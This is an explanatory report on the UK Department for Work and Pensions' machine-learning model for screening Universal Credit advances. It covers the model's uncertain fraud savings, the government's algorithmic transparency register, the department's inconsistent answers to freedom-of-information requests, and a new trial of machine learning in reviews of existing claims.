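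Direct savings may understate the model's value, because fraudsters who expect to be caught may stop trying. The DWP argues that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud than the model has stopped directly. But Schofield acknowledged that the department infers the amount of fraud in advances from its wider statistics, rather than by checking a random sample of advances. The department estimated between £20 million and £85 million for 2021-22, around the time the model came into use, and between £0 and £60 million for 2024-25. Both ranges include £50 million, so fraud could have stayed at that level throughout. When the DWP official Neil Couling gave the second range to the committee, the MP Rupert Lowe objected that the figure "cannot be zero". Couling agreed that it might be £5 million.

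This uncertainty makes it hard to say how well the model works. It stops less than 3% of the total if £60 million of fraud and error gets through each year, but may stop about a quarter if only £5 million does. Either way, advances are a minor part of the department's losses. The National Audit Office reported in July 2026 that the DWP had overpaid £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025-26, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit, down from 9.7% a year earlier. The auditors attributed most of the fall to less fraud over earnings, such as undeclared income from self-employment, which the Advances model is not designed to find.

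In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion of those referrals it had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, since the Advances model refers requests for advances, not claims, and sends them to staff who approve or decline them, not to investigators. Greenwood did not mention the model or give any of the rates.

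## How open has the government become about its algorithms?

The British government publishes far more about its algorithms than it did in November 2024, when Booth reported that departments were not using its public register. The register has since grown from a handful of entries to more than a hundred. After years of refusals, the DWP has also released a fairness assessment and a description of the Advances model. But most of this material describes how tools are meant to work. Figures that would let an outsider check how a tool treats people are still rare, and the DWP declined to give an MP any in October 2026.

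### A register without legal force

The register is built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template in which a public body describes a tool's purpose, owner, data and risks, and how staff use its output. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the government first published the standard in November 2021 and revised it after a pilot. In March 2024 it began phasing in a requirement for central departments to use the standard.

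Each organisation lists its own algorithmic tools. It must then publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or that interacts directly with the public. A fraud model and a chatbot on a government website would both qualify, but software that only helps civil servants draft emails presumably would not. The policy allows exemptions, and a department can also withhold some fields from a published record on the same grounds it would use to refuse a freedom of information request.

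The permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in each department, approved the scope of this policy, but it has no statutory force. This makes it weaker than the Freedom of Information Act, which the Information Commissioner can enforce. Nobody has a comparable power to act when a department fails to register a tool.

Booth reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since registration became mandatory, and Peter Kyle admitted this. A batch of records appeared in December.

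No source says the article prompted that batch of records. The Government Digital Service attributes the register's growth to the rollout that began in March 2024, and records published within weeks of the article were probably already in preparation. Booth may have sped some of them up, but the timing alone can't show that.

The register kept growing after that. The Government Digital Service added 53 records in the year to May 2025, bringing the total from six to 59. The register grew slightly faster over the next 11 months or so, reaching 125 records by April 2026.

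These totals are a poor measure of openness because the records differ widely in importance. One covers the supercomputer that the Met Office uses to forecast the weather. Another describes how the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides which garages to inspect. Camden Council in London has registered a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on their rent, and the energy department has registered one that gives people a rebate on their bills without an application. The weather supercomputer and the rent tool each count as one record, but a mistake by the rent tool is much more likely to affect how an official treats a particular person.

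Departments also decide for themselves which of their tools are in scope, and the number of published records doesn't show how many are missing. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service hoped to complete the outstanding records over the following year. By then the Advances model, probably the most widely discussed algorithm in the benefits system, had been live for three years and still had no published record.

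### What MPs got from the DWP

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee had been asking about the DWP's models for two years before Booth wrote about bias. Currie and Spring quote its November 2022 report, where the committee noted that the DWP had assessed how the models might affect groups with protected characteristics but had not published the inconclusive results. The committee warned that this secrecy "risks eroding public trust in the benefit system".

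In December 2023 it went further, recommending that the DWP consider explicitly whether data analytics and machine learning were delaying or reducing legitimate claims, how many people this affected, and whether they came disproportionately from particular groups. This request is more demanding than one for a fairness analysis, because relative rates don't show how many people a model affects.

The Public Accounts Committee took evidence from the DWP again on 5 December 2024, the day before Booth's article on bias appeared. Twelve days later Andrew Western refused to publish the original equality impact assessment. The committee published its report, *DWP Customer Service and Accounts 2023-24*, on 31 January 2025. According to Currie and Spring, the committee criticised the department for its continuing lack of disclosure and revealed that the DWP had carried out a fairness assessment in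 2024 but had not released it to the House.

This was apparently the document behind Booth's story, so a member of the public had obtained a redacted copy months before the committee complained that MPs had not.

The government replied formally to the committee on 6 May 2025, and in July the DWP published its fairness assessment for 2024-25. This was a substantial change, because the department now disclosed which groups the model referred more often, including unfavourable results. The DWP had promised the committee an analysis of this kind before Booth wrote his article. The article may have added to the pressure, but no source says it changed the department's decision.

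MPs discussed the model with DWP officials on 4 December 2025, at the hearing for the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). The department added the model to the register on 16 December. A day later, when the model had been running for three and a half years, Schofield sent the committee his letter on the model's savings. Trendall calls the letter's figures the first on the model's impact to become public.

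### What the register entry leaves out

The DWP withheld 17 of the roughly 50 fields in its entry for the Advances model, including the model's name and version. It withheld eight of the nine fields about the data used to develop the model, and filled in the ninth, on sensitive attributes, with a link to the fairness assessment.

The department cites section 31 for each of the 17 fields, using it to keep details from fraudsters. This is convincing for some of the missing information, because people who knew which details of a claim raised the score could invent different ones.

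The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters is much less convincing for other fields in the entry, such as those on whether the development data were complete and representative and how the DWP cleaned them. A general answer to either would help outsiders judge whether the model had learned from a skewed set of past cases, and it is hard to see what a fraudster would gain from it. The DWP even withheld the type of data, although it says elsewhere in the entry that the model works on Universal Credit claims.

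Some completed fields are not very informative either. Under "Risks and mitigations", the DWP repeats its conclusion that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment and names no risks.

The entry does include one useful commitment, that the DWP will retrain the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. The DWP gives no threshold for either, but MPs can now ask whether it has kept this commitment.

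Official bodies can examine some of the DWP's claims, but the public has to take their word for the result. The DWP says publication would help fraudsters, and the Information Commissioner has accepted a similar argument from the department. The watchdog for EU citizens' rights has seen classified information about whether the model uses nationality. Critics of the secrecy therefore overstate slightly when they reply that nobody outside the department can test the claim about fraudsters because the DWP withholds the details a test would require.

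Secrecy can also work against the department. Foxglove was largely reassured by what it eventually learned, but said the department should have published the information earlier. Publishing it earlier might have spared both sides much of the dispute.

### Similar requests, different answers

The DWP's answers to the 51 information requests that Currie and Spring collected also cast doubt on the argument that releasing documents would help fraudsters. A document that would help criminals should be equally dangerous whoever asks for it. All of these requests went through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes the replies, so a document released to one person was available to everybody.

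The table shows the outcomes by the date of the request.

| Date of request | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Information not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to May 2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

The DWP refused a third of the requests in both the first period and the last, so there is little sign that it became more open. But the numbers are small, and people asked different questions over time.

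The full answers also revealed less than the word "full" suggests. All three in the first period concerned the General Matching Service, which looks for inconsistencies between records. In the last period, one requester learned when the Advances model had gone live and what happens after it flags a claim. The other three received general documents, such as a data glossary and a guide to automated decision-making. None of the seven answers included a model's error rate.

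The DWP's handling of requests for its February 2024 fairness analysis is the clearest case of inconsistency. After completing the analysis, the DWP refused two people who had asked for the model's fairness analysis or equality impact assessment. It then released the analysis to a third person, whose request became the basis of Booth's story.

The DWP was also inconsistent about releasing its data protection impact assessment of the Advances model. It refused to give such assessments to two requesters, but gave this one to two others after they complained to the Information Commissioner. By March 2024 it had released the same assessment to someone else with far fewer redactions.

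In another case the DWP's answers appear to contradict each other. In December 2023 someone asked for data protection and equality assessments of the four newer models, and the department replied that the exercise had "not commenced". But by February 2023 it had already released a heavily redacted data protection assessment of one of them, the model for undeclared partners, and by March 2024 another requester had obtained data protection assessments for all four. The department may have meant that only the equality assessments had not begun, but in that case its reply was misleading.

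Persistence helped in four cases, in which the DWP released documents only after the requester had gone to the commissioner. Precise requests also did better, at least between 2019 and 2021. Four people who asked for specific documents in those years received them with light redactions, while general questions about fraud detection tended to fail. This favours campaigners and journalists who already know what a document is called. Claimants who want to know why a payment is late are unlikely to ask for a document by name, such as "DPIA 1300".

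The department became less open on at least one subject. In 2023 it referred a requester to its published guide for fraud investigators. In 2024 it removed the guide from the government's website. It then rejected a request for the guide as vexatious, saying it was no longer a single document and was now on an internal site.

The collection includes only requests that people made through one website and that matched the researchers' search terms. It leaves out requests that charities or newspapers made privately, so its proportions may not be typical of all the DWP's replies. But this doesn't weaken the evidence of inconsistency, since a few conflicting answers are enough to establish it.

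Currie and Spring recommended that the DWP put the documents it had already released on the ATRS register, so that people would no longer have to search for them. When the department registered the Advances model five months later, it linked to the 2025 fairness assessment but not to the 2024 analysis or the data protection assessment, although both were already public.

### Machine learning in reviews of existing claims

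In November 2026 the DWP's permanent secretary disclosed that the department was running a live test of machine learning in Targeted Case Reviews. In these reviews, which began in 2022, staff check Universal Credit claims already in payment. Currie and Spring say there are more than 5,000 reviewers.

Asked in 2023 whether its Universal Credit reviews involved automation, the DWP said they did, but that they used no model or machine learning. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing an AI system to help select claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the system could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

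In an October reply to Ben Spencer, published by UK Parliament, the minister Lilian Greenwood had listed the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews among the department's measures against fraud and error, without mentioning machine learning. Her denial that such models refer claims directly for fraud investigation may have been accurate, since a review is not formally a fraud investigation and the test may have started later. But Spencer had asked about claims that models refer for investigation, and the reply gave MPs no indication that the DWP was about to disclose such a test.

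Much more money is at stake in the reviews than in advances. Greenwood said the DWP had committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31. The reviews are only one of several measures that count towards this, but the Advances model's direct savings are tiny by comparison. The consequences for claimants may be greater too. A mistaken referral of an advance usually delays an honest person by a day, whereas a review concerns a benefit that someone may already depend on for rent and food.

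The DWP gave the same assurance about advances, that staff make the decisions, and it has the same weakness here. This time, however, the public has learned about the model while it is still being tested. With the Advances model, the DWP confirmed that it was using machine learning only after the system had gone live, and it took another three years to publish detailed results by group. It can now publish a fairness analysis of the new model before deciding whether to use it routinely.

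In November 2026 a minister said that the government has no central record of the AI models its departments use. The ATRS register has grown, but it can't serve as that record because it covers only tools that affect or deal with the public, and a department may withhold a model's name, as the DWP did. The Big Issue has complained that the DWP "has not been clear on just how much it uses AI".

MPs therefore have to question departments one at a time. On 18 November Spencer asked the DWP whether it used any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from a developer based in China. According to UK Parliament's record, Greenwood replied eight days later that it did not. The DWP evidently knows enough about its own models to answer that quickly. If other departments know as much about theirs, the government could compile a central record largely by asking them.
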